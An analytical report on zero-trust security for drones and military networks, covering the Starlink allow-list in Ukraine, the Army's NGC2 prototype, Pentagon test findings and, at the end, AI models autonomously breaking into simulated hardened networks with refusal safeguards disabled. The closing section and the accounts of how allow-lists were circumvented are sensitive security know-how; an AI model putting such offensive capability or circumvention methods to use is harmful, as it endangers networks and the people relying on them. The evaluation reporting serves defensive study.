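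In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, the drone also records every access decision and override while disconnected, and uploads the record when it reconnects. Each entry includes a cryptographic link to the one before, so deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Malicious software could still write false entries or cut off the end of the record, so operators should compare it with other drones' records.

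When a network splits in two, both halves may make valid decisions that conflict. One half might expel a drone that the other half has just given a new task. The safest rule is to keep the drone expelled until a person reviews the decision. An enemy could abuse that rule by making false accusations, so an accusation from one drone shouldn't be enough to expel another.

### A ship that degrades in stages

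In *Zero Trust at Sea*, Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan propose a design in which ships lose central control more gradually. They divide a ship's systems into nested groups, such as the bridge, engineering and the crew's network. Each group has its own policy decision and enforcement points, and a command group under the ship's master sits above them. If the satellite link fails, the ship makes its own decisions. If damage then cuts the network inside the ship, engineering can still decide who may operate the engine.

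The system also bases access on several kinds of evidence. If a crew member's protective goggles prevent face recognition, for example, it weighs the remaining evidence, including the state of the ship and the device in use. In an emergency, it can temporarily let a junior technician make critical repairs. In one case, a manufacturer needs to repair the engine controls remotely. The rules block changes while the ship is manoeuvring, but the master can temporarily override them.

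The hijacking case shows how awkward overrides can be. Croteau and colleagues reject a physical switch that bypasses the security because pirates could use it too. Without a switch, though, the pirates might harm the crew until somebody unlocked the controls. They propose putting the command system in a fortified room where the crew can retreat. A coast guard with a legal right to seize the ship would face the same locked controls, a problem the team leaves to future research.

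An unmanned boat has no crew to threaten, but without a master aboard to approve exceptions, planners would have to write them in advance or accept that the boat will reject some reasonable requests. The nested design still applies, since a boat cut off from shore could keep its steering and sensors in separate groups.

Croteau and colleagues have not built their framework, but they checked it by reasoning through four cases, three of them set on a real container ship. The US Navy tried zero trust on unmanned boats at sea during its 2024 Trident Warrior exercise. Leister (2024), in the Navy article *PMW 130 leads the charge in implementing zero trust architecture*, quotes the lead researcher as saying the trial was important to demonstrate the viability of the chosen defences. The article gives no figures for outages, wrongful refusals or attacks, so it establishes little more than that the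 trial took place.

### Changing radio networks in flight

A drone may also lose one network and join another. Shelby examines what happens to earlier checks when it moves between mobile networks, long-range low-power radio, Wi-Fi and satellite. Shelby scores trust from 0 to 1 as a weighted average of five parts: identity, device, context, network and policy enforcement. The scores and energy figures are reasoned estimates, not measurements.

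In the worked example, a drone leaves 4G coverage and falls back on low-power radio. The new network can't recognise the drone's 4G identity, so the identity part of its score drops to zero, as does the network security part. The attestation result mostly carries over because it describes the drone rather than the link. Shelby says the overall score falls from 0.82 to 0.24, but the listed parts add up to only 0.19. Logging in again raises the score to about 0.5, which is still below the example's minimum of 0.6, and repeating the checks can't raise it further on the low-power network.

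On a 90-minute inspection flight, this leaves the drone's data connection below the minimum for about 48 minutes, or 53 per cent of the mission. A strict system would refuse access throughout. The operator could instead set a lower minimum for weak networks and limit the damage by allowing fewer actions on them, but would also have to account for an enemy who jams the better network to push the drone onto the weaker one.

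Shelby argues that repeating the checks every 30 seconds would also use a lot of energy, between 15 and 40 per cent of the drone's budget for communications and computing. The published figures don't support this. The drone would run 180 checks in 90 minutes. Even if each used 0.85 joules, the highest figure in the mission's energy table, the total would be 153 joules, or at most 8.5 per cent of a budget that Shelby puts at 1,800 to 4,300 joules.

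Time on the radio looks like the bigger obstacle. Shelby estimates that a full set of checks takes about 6.2 seconds on the low-power network, and that reusing signed evidence from the previous network cuts this to 2.1 seconds. At its slowest setting, the low-power network carries 51 bytes per message, so a 3,309-byte post-quantum signature, the size *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes for drones, would need 65 messages. The preprint therefore reserves such signatures for important reports and protects routine ones with short tags based on a shared key.

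### Is a stored permission still zero trust?

A disconnected drone checks each request against rules set before take-off and a credential that was valid when the link failed. Critics can fairly object that this relies on past checks, and that it resembles the old network perimeter, except that trust is limited by time rather than by a network boundary.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the drone can still verify a signature, request a fresh attestation, notice odd behaviour and refuse anything outside the current task, and that only its information from elsewhere is out of date. Limiting permissions also reduces what an enemy gains when a check fails. On an eight-hour mission, a captured drone with six permissions and no expiry gives an enemy 2,880 permission-minutes. With two task permissions that expire within an hour, it gives at most 120, which is 96 per cent less.

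The reply is convincing for permissions whose misuse does harm gradually, such as watching another drone's video. It is much weaker for actions that need only one request, such as ordering an attack or sending a whole group onto a new route, because an enemy could do either in far less than an hour. A stored permission is a poor substitute for a current check on those actions, so the drone should refuse them until it has a working link to someone who can approve them. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* takes this position in its swarm example, where disconnected drones may navigate and classify what they see but may not attack on their own.

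## The Starlink allow-list in Ukraine

In January 2026, Russian drones were staying connected through Starlink, an American satellite internet service that Ukraine's own forces also relied on. Ukraine and SpaceX, which runs Starlink, responded with an allow-list, under which only approved terminals could connect. It applied to every Starlink terminal in the country, civilian and military.

### Russian drones on an American network

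SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that the troops were using the terminals for fixed communications at the front by the end of 2023. Two years later they began mounting them on drones in large numbers.

*Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, describes how Starlink let Russian forces control drones at longer range. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 kilometres, but operators could control it much further away with Starlink. In January, Russian drones attacked vehicles on a major highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The faster BM-35 had a reported range of 500 kilometres with a terminal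 aboard, and Russian forces flew BM-35s over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January.

The next day, drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The strike became the public reason for acting against Starlink-guided drones, though the evidence that these drones used Starlink is weak. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought they might have used a mesh network, in which drones relay one another's signals.

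Jamming a satellite link from the ground is hard, and enough noise to block Russian terminals would also have blocked Ukrainian ones nearby. SpaceX could instead refuse service to one terminal while still serving the one next to it.

### From a speed limit to a register

SpaceX's first restriction, around 1 February, cut off terminals that moved too fast. The Insider's *No connection* puts the limit at 90 kilometres per hour, while a Ukrainian analyst quoted in March in Kitachayev's (2026) *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* put it at 70. Either limit would stop a BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200, but not a reconnaissance drone flying at 40 to 60. The limit also disrupted Ukrainian units, and Beskrestnov apologised to them for what he called a temporary emergency measure, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*.

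Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced the allow-list on 2 February. On 5 February he said that the first approved terminals were working and the Russian ones were blocked. The process had four steps:

1. The owner looked up the terminal's identifiers, which are on the box or in the Starlink account.
2. Soldiers submitted them through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Businesses used a government website, and civilians went to a public service centre or a post office.
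3. Ukrainian officials added the approved terminals to the list, at first once a day.
4. SpaceX's network refused service to any terminal in Ukraine that was not on the list.

In zero-trust terms, Ukraine made the policy decision and SpaceX's network was the policy enforcement point. The arrangement did not need credentials that work offline, because a Starlink terminal that can't reach the network is useless anyway.

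Blocking unlisted terminals by default also meant Ukraine did not have to identify each Russian one. To ban terminals individually, it would have needed their identifiers, and the Russians had begun adding explosives to Molniya drones to destroy the terminal if the drone came down.

| Zero-trust element | Did the scheme include it? |
|---|---|
| Device identity | Yes, through the terminal's identifiers |
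| Refusal by default | Yes |
| Central revocation | Yes, SpaceX could block a terminal after approval |
| Least privilege | Partly, because ordinary approved terminals worked only when still or moving slowly |
| Checks on behaviour and location | Partly, through the speed limit and the terminal's position |
| Proof of who holds an approved terminal | No |

The last gap, remote registration, was the most serious. Nova Post, a private postal company, let each person register up to three terminals. Anyone with more than one had to bring them to a branch, but someone with only one could register it remotely. Officials could therefore approve a terminal without seeing it, even if Russian troops already had it.

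Checking terminals' locations could narrow the gap. The analyst in Kitachayev's article argued that SpaceX would see an approved terminal on the Russian side of the front and could block it. This works well far behind Russian lines but is much less reliable near the front, where the two armies' positions are often mixed. Ukraine also flies its own Starlink drones over occupied territory, so a rule that blocked every terminal there would have grounded them too.

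### Ukrainian units that lost service

The allow-list also cut off some Ukrainian units. On 5 February, Beskrestnov acknowledged problems in units that had not promptly submitted lists of their privately owned terminals, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. He later said that the disruption had not been serious and that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time, but he gave no count of the affected units. The Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) repeated his assessment in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), but its source was Beskrestnov himself, who was responsible for the matter at the ministry.

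Even a small failure rate could affect many units. The Insider estimated that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, only half of them supplied through official channels. If Ukrainian forces used 50,000 and 2 per cent missed the deadline, 1,000 terminals would have stopped working on the same day. Because updates were daily, a unit that submitted its details just after one had to wait almost 24 hours for the next, and the average wait would have been about 12 hours even without a backlog.

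Registration was hard partly because many units had bought terminals themselves or received them from volunteers. One soldier told Euromaidan Press that half the equipment was "off the books." Earlier attempts to collect the data had failed because soldiers feared their commanders would take the terminals away.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promised that soldiers would not have to transfer private terminals to their unit's inventory or hand over account passwords. It later let any DELTA user register a terminal without going through a communications officer, as UNN's *Verifying Starlink for the military has become easier* reported. This made wrongful cut-offs less likely, but it might also let someone who stole one soldier's DELTA login get a Russian terminal approved.

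The ministry could have reduced the disruption by comparing the list with the terminals active near Ukrainian positions before enforcing it, then warning units whose terminals were not listed. But each day of preparation would have kept Russian drones connected for another day. A short period of wrongful cut-offs was probably acceptable in February, provided that units had a backup radio and a quick way to restore service.

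### How much did the cut-off hurt Russian forces?

Among Ukrainian officials, Beskrestnov called the allow-list's effect a catastrophe for the Russians, and Fedorov said the number of Russian video streams from the front had fallen to an eleventh of its previous level. The commander Andriy Biletsky estimated that Russian strikes had become 20 to 40 per cent less effective. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives the same range for Russian drone attacks near the front, so it may be repeating Biletsky's estimate rather than confirming it.

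One frequently cited official figure is weak evidence of the allow-list's effect. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so the count on 1 February was unusually high and the later ones were fairly normal. The drop also began on 2 February, before the allow-list took effect.

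The network analysis company Kentik measured a fall of about 75 per cent in Starlink traffic in Ukraine, and the internet company Cloudflare recorded a sharp drop on 4 February. Neither measurement came from the two armies. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* takes this as a sign that Russia had not found a way around the block. The figures show that the network refused a great many terminals, but not whose they were. If registered users' traffic had stayed the same, the disconnected terminals would have carried three quarters of all Starlink traffic in the country. Some of that traffic must have come from Ukrainians who had not yet registered.

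Ukrainian forces also regained ground in February. Estimates ranged from 49 to about 300 square kilometres, partly because analysts disagreed about which areas Ukraine controlled. The Insider notes that Ukraine had moved large forces to the area, which may explain part of the advance. On 10 February, Russia's internet regulator also began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. Any effect on coordination after that date could have come from either the Telegram slowdown or the Starlink allow-list.

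The evidence is better for drones that Russian operators had been steering by Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War found that Rubikon, the Russian drone unit behind many of the January highway strikes, stopped giving locations for its strikes after 4 February. Rubikon may have deliberately left the locations out of its propaganda channel, but Ukrainian soldiers separately told The Insider that the Molniya drones attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

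Russian forces kept their radios, cables and shorter-range drones. One Ukrainian drone operator estimated that the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity, while other soldiers noticed no change in the shelling, according to Newser's summary of BBC reporting, *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling*. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems," which is more convincing than the operator's estimate. The allow-list seems to have removed most Starlink-guided attack drones for a time and slowed Russian coordination, but the public evidence doesn't support a reliable percentage for the offensive capacity lost across the whole army.

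### Slower links and borrowed names

Russian forces began replacing Starlink within days. According to Beskrestnov, by 9 February they were sending the front large numbers of terminals for Russia's Yamal and Express satellites. They also laid cables, set up Wi-Fi relays and made more use of mesh networks.

The Russian satellites are a poor substitute for steering a drone because they are geostationary, which means they orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. Video has to travel up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command has to make the same trip back:

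delay = 4 × 35,800 km / 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.48 seconds

A drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres during that delay of about 0.48 seconds. For a Starlink satellite 550 kilometres up, the calculated delay is about 0.007 seconds, or 30 centimetres of flight, though processing and ground networks add to both delays. The Russian dishes are also large, which makes them hard to hide and impractical on small drones.

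A mesh network works better for drones, but it needs several drones with suitable modems in the air, and a gap in the chain can cut off the drones beyond it. The Institute for the Study of War therefore doubted that a mesh network could reproduce the intensity of January's precise strikes. It expected Russia to need at least six months to recreate some of the effect.

The other approach was to get Russian terminals onto the allow-list. Russian handlers paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names and, according to Ukrainian officials, blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into doing the same. A Ukrainian hacker group exploited the demand by offering fake registration services on Telegram. The Insider reports that Russian soldiers gave the group the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and paid it almost $6,000.

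The fraud became more organised over the summer. In July, Ukraine's security service (SSU) accused two men of registering 76 terminals for Russian intelligence. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that they had used forged passports and an unwitting postal worker. In a separate case that month, the SSU announced the arrest of a man in Dnipro who had allegedly used other people's personal data to get more than 1,000 terminals approved at post offices. With a limit of three terminals per person, he would have needed at least 334 names, unless the clerks were not enforcing the limit.

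The service says it blocked all the terminals in both cases, which shows that central revocation worked once investigators had found the fraud, but not how long the terminals had been working or how many others remained undiscovered. In August the service arrested another man over 27 terminals, one of which had already reached Russian troops in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*.

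The government later amended the rules to require owners to report within ten days that they have given a terminal to someone else, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Starlink owners are required to report the transfer of the terminal*. The rule helps prosecutors, but a paid accomplice won't report the transfer. Requiring owners to show each terminal in person every few months would be a stronger check on who holds it, but it would cut off soldiers who couldn't leave the front. Military terminals would need a different check, perhaps by an officer who visits the unit.

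The allow-list's lasting effect is harder to judge than its initial one. Khimich argues that a mass civilian service cannot reliably prevent military misuse, and the July case supports this. But a thousand approved terminals are far fewer than Russian forces seem to have lost, and the speed limit still applied to ordinary terminals. An approved terminal could restore communications in a trench and still be unusable on a fast drone. The allow-list therefore probably kept restricting Russian drones through the summer but became less effective at blocking ordinary communications.

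### Speed limits on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's drones could fly faster than the limit because they used military accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's service for government customers. On the night of 13–14 October, drones with these accounts began to lose their connections in flight.

The reported speed threshold varies from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour across different drones and units, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that terminals were working again at up to 160 kilometres per hour, but Militarnyi reported the next day that service was not yet fully back to normal. Even the higher limit was a problem for air defence, because Russia's Shahed attack drones fly at roughly 180 kilometres per hour and an interceptor that loses its link at 160 can't catch one from behind.

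Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to slow Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that President Trump had made such a request, and the White House called the disruption a technical malfunction (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides any limits on its use. The anonymous accounts match what Ukrainian officials say American officials told them, so a deliberate restriction is more likely than a fault, but it remains unclear who gave the order.

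This disruption relied on the same kind of control as the allow-list, though the allow-list did not cause it. SpaceX's network could apply one speed limit to ordinary terminals and another to military accounts. This let Ukraine restrict Russian drones without grounding its own, but it also let someone else restrict Ukraine's drones. Ukraine decided which terminals belonged on the list but could not guarantee service to any of them. Paying for the service did not guarantee it either, since the disruption happened even though Germany was reportedly funding the Starshield contract until April 2027.

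Ukraine's unmanned boats had run into this dependence in 2022, when an attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea failed for lack of a Starlink connection. In both accounts given by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, a decision by Musk, the head of SpaceX, stopped the operation. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the service switched off, but later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been active and that Musk had refused a request to extend it.

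A fault can also cut off Starlink service without anyone deciding to do so. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that units had to carry out missions without live video. Spare Starlink terminals would not have helped, because they used the same network.

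Russia plans to reduce its own dependence on Starlink with Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites. Its developers missed the December 2025 date for the first launches, and in October 2026 *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) described the network as still under construction. *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) argues that Ukrainian commanders should look for a replacement too. Replacing Starlink entirely would take years. In the meantime, commanders could fit their most important drones with a second link from a different provider and reserve Starlink-only drones for missions whose failure they could accept.

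## The Army's battlefield network and what official security tests find

Ukraine's allow-list controlled which terminals could join Starlink, but a network's owner also has to control what users can do once they are connected. The US Army had this problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that gives soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders the same live data. On 5 September 2025, an Army official warned in an internal memo that the Army could neither limit nor record what users of the prototype did.

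The warning matters for unmanned platforms because soldiers also use NGC2 to run drone operations. A drone with a secure radio link and verified flight software is still exposed if an intruder can get into the network that carries its video and orders.

### Three findings and the missing controls

Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo, was the prototype's authorising official. Before most US military systems can be used, such an official must accept their security risk in writing, which is called an authority to operate. Chiulli thought an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk", according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*,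 a Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg.

| Finding | Missing zero-trust control |
|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open all applications and data | Least privilege, with a decision on each request |
| No log of what users did | Monitoring, and use of the records to improve the rules |
| Outside companies' software ran without an Army security assessment | Checks on software before the network trusts it |

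The first finding describes the old perimeter model. On the prototype, someone who stole a supply clerk's login could have opened classified information that the clerk had no reason to see. A policy decision point would have compared each request with the user's clearance and current task, limiting the thief to supply records.

Without logs, the Army couldn't have worked out afterwards what a thief had taken, and might not have known about the theft. It also couldn't use any rule based on a user's past behaviour.

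One of the outside applications had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. These counts are a poor measure of danger because code scans also flag flaws that an attacker could never reach. But nobody had yet identified the serious ones, and Chiulli wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

Chiulli also blamed haste. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. On 16 September, eleven days after the memo's date, soldiers held a live-fire howitzer exercise during the prototype's first field test. Public statements don't show whether the repairs were complete by then.

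### What Anduril, Palantir and the Army replied

Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with them in the normal course of development. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype had left out.

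This plausibly explains the missing access limits and logs, since developers often leave security features off at first, as PX4 does with message signing. It doesn't explain the third finding, because no setting in Lattice can assess another company's code.

Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, but a user with permission to open everything can do so without exploiting a vulnerability.

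Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the developer sort the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place, as Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. On this account, the process worked because a reviewer found serious faults in a prototype only weeks old, when they were still easy to fix.

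The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the use of a memo and wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said. A conversation is quicker, but it leaves no record that later officials could use to check the repairs. The public knows about these faults only because somebody leaked the memo.

The purpose of NGC2 also makes the first fault hard to fix. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained in GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* that data was "siloed in all these different places". The Army wants to remove those barriers so that commanders can decide faster, but least privilege requires new ones. To share data faster and still restrict access, somebody has to specify who needs which data for which task, and update the rules as units change.

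### From prototype to wider use

The Army expanded the programme quickly in 2026. In June it chose Anduril, with Palantir still its partner, to lead work on the data layer that all the applications share, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The choice was part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. As a result, Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version, was left to help install Anduril's.

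About 10,000 soldiers took the system into the Mojave Desert in July for a ten-day exercise. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) describes overheated hardware and fairly frequent connection problems. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The Army nevertheless declared in *Army leaders* (2026) that the prototyping was finished and the system was ready to scale.

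By September the first unit was replacing an older network with NGC2 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The commander responsible for the rollout said its pace now depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

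### Has anyone confirmed the repairs?

No public test result confirms them. The fullest description of the system's security since the memo, Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), relies on Army officials, who say more about some of the three findings than others.

Joe Welch, who ran the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The system now has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The applications change constantly, so security teams keep scanning them after installation.

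Recent testing also gave some evidence of better monitoring. Software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined the application while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The system therefore records at least some of what applications do, but the incident doesn't show whether the system also records what each user does.

The evidence is weakest on access to data. Soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further controls running in the background. A single login is compatible with zero trust if those controls check every later request. The officials did not say whether soldiers can now open only the data that their clearance allows and their task requires, which was the subject of Chiulli's most serious finding.

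Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences over the past year and given its findings to the developers. Those findings could settle the question, but the Army has not published them.

### Earlier warnings about weapon systems

The Pentagon's test office had made similar criticisms of an earlier Army battlefield network. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2016), it wrote that the network, though improved, "continues to demonstrate cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The office also saw a risk to the wider defence network because so many systems were interconnected.

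In 2018 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed several years of security tests. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) reports that testers had routinely found mission-threatening vulnerabilities in weapons under development. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Officials in charge of the weapons still believed they were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

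Some programmes were slow to fix known flaws. One had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Another took months to install patches that were due within three weeks, because each patch needed extensive testing, according to The Intercept (2018). Some operators had seen so many false warnings that they ignored the ones set off by a simulated attack.

These cases are too old to show how secure weapons are today, but they do show why a second test is stronger evidence than an assurance that engineers have mitigated a fault.

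Later GAO work showed partial progress. GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more but had signed some contracts that contained no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so the Pentagon may have to pay extra for security it left out. In GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), four of 24 business computing programmes still had no plan for zero trust, although the Pentagon's deadline is 2027 and office systems are easier to secure this way than battlefield ones.

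GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) criticises programmes that were late because they took a fast route to production with technology that wasn't ready. The criticism applies only partly to NGC2. The Army built it largely from commercial products that already worked, but nobody had yet secured the combined system.

### The Pentagon test office's latest figures

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges major US weapons independently of the people who buy them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, when the office judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and the shortfalls were mainly cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years it had found 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent.

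The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is weak evidence of improvement. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more passes out of 12 would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The office also tests different systems each year, and "survivable" means able to withstand missiles and chemical weapons as well as hackers.

DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One limitation it lists is that cyber testers could not test some networks or subsystems.

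The report has no separate entry for NGC2. In contrast, DOT&E's cyber teams published six independent assessments in a single year of the Joint Fires Network, another new military network, which shares targeting data among US forces. Those assessments helped its developers fix problems early, and the Army's network would benefit from the same treatment.

For unmanned platforms, the findings on radio matter most because these machines depend on radio links. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. Two years later, its cyber teams still needed more expertise in systems that exchange vital data by radio, and the test ranges needed better surrogates and test environments for unmanned systems.

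DOT&E's assessments also offer some support for zero trust. In fiscal 2022, the office judged from exercises that even partial use of zero-trust principles could help units fight through a cyberattack if they had experienced defenders. It presented this as a possibility, not a measured gain.

### What classification hides

Published test reports usually leave out the specific flaws because an enemy could use them. They may also leave out the type of attacker the testers imitated and whether anyone has fixed the flaws. A reader who learns that a system failed can't tell whether the testers guessed a default password or spent months developing a new attack.

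According to DOT&E's public summary of a classified 2024 report, the second version of the Army's older command-post software withstood attackers inside and outside the network as well as the first version had. The summary doesn't disclose how well the first version did, so readers can't tell from it whether either version was secure.

A favourable result can be just as narrow. DOT&E has reported that a new infrared sensor pod adds no cyber risk to the F/A-18 fighter, but this doesn't mean the fighter itself is secure.

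The Pentagon could publish more without helping an enemy. For NGC2, it could disclose whether an independent team has retested the three faults from the memo and how many are still open.

### Why a failed test tells more than a passed one

When a red team breaks in, it proves that at least one way in exists. When it doesn't, the system may be secure, or the team may have missed something. Suppose a system has three exploitable flaws, and a red team has a 20 per cent chance of finding each in the time it has. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all three is

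0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

The system passes about half of such tests with all three flaws intact, and a real attacker needs to find only one.

A pass is stronger evidence of security when the testers have plenty of time and information. The red team on DARPA's helicopter had six weeks and access to the source code, but many military tests are more restricted. DOT&E found that commanders remained cautious about cyberattacks that might spoil an exercise and allowed mainly controlled, low-impact ones. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states' hackers. The 2025 report still calls for more trained testers. A staff shortage kept DOT&E from observing one assessment of the Pentagon's office software.

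This makes it hard to interpret one of the report's more encouraging observations, that red teams are having more trouble getting into military networks and staying there. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may not have kept up with the technology. In response, DOT&E asks for more resources for the red teams, which is sensible in either case.

A failed test is also limited evidence, because testers sometimes start with a login or other inside access that an enemy would first have to obtain, and engineers may have fixed the flaw since. But it does show a specific flaw to repair and retest.

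### AI attackers and older test results

A red team's result also depends on what attackers could do at the time. AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks since most of the tests above took place.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on simulated networks called ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, which requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

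On 1 December 2026 the institute reported results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range simulates a hardened company network, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

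The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had turned off the safeguards that make a model refuse such work, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack.

The lack of defenders matters most when an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five:

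1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

This holds only if the attempts are independent and the failed ones don't alert anybody. When AISI described its ranges earlier in 2026, they had no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a network with good logs, defenders could notice the first failed attempt and stop the intruder from trying again. The NGC2 prototype in Chiulli's memo had no record of user activity, so an intruder could probably have tried repeatedly without anyone noticing.

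Safeguards on AI models offer limited protection against a hostile state, which could steal a model or download an open-weight one and remove the safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but it cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability.

Older passes therefore lose value quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long human experts need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded even that trend. At that rate, the length would have grown about ninefold in the 15 months between September 2025 and December 2026:

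2^(15 / 4.7) ≈ 9

All six of DOT&E's "survivable" verdicts for fiscal 2025 date from before that period.

If AI raised the chance of finding each of the three flaws in the example from 20 to 60 per cent, the system would pass only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, of tests, even with its code unchanged. Better testing doesn't make a failed result out of date, because a flaw that human testers could exploit in 2018 remains exploitable until somebody repairs it.

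The same models can help defenders. The Pentagon is short of testers, but it could have AI attack its own networks every time the software changes and have people review the results. This would suit NGC2 particularly well because its vendors update it too often for occasional human tests to keep up.

### Office networks and flight software

The institute's result applies fairly directly to a system like NGC2, which has user accounts, servers and many applications, much like a company network. It applies less directly to the software that flies a drone.

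An intruder in an office network can move between computers, collecting passwords, and can usually stay connected for days. A flight controller is a small computer with few inputs and no staff accounts to steal. Someone attacking it by radio has to be within range while the drone is in the air, which may be only half an hour. A failed attempt may also crash the drone, which would end the attack.

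AI also appears to be getting better at attacking systems outside office networks, though from a lower level. The later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, half its success rate on the company network. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI nevertheless could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

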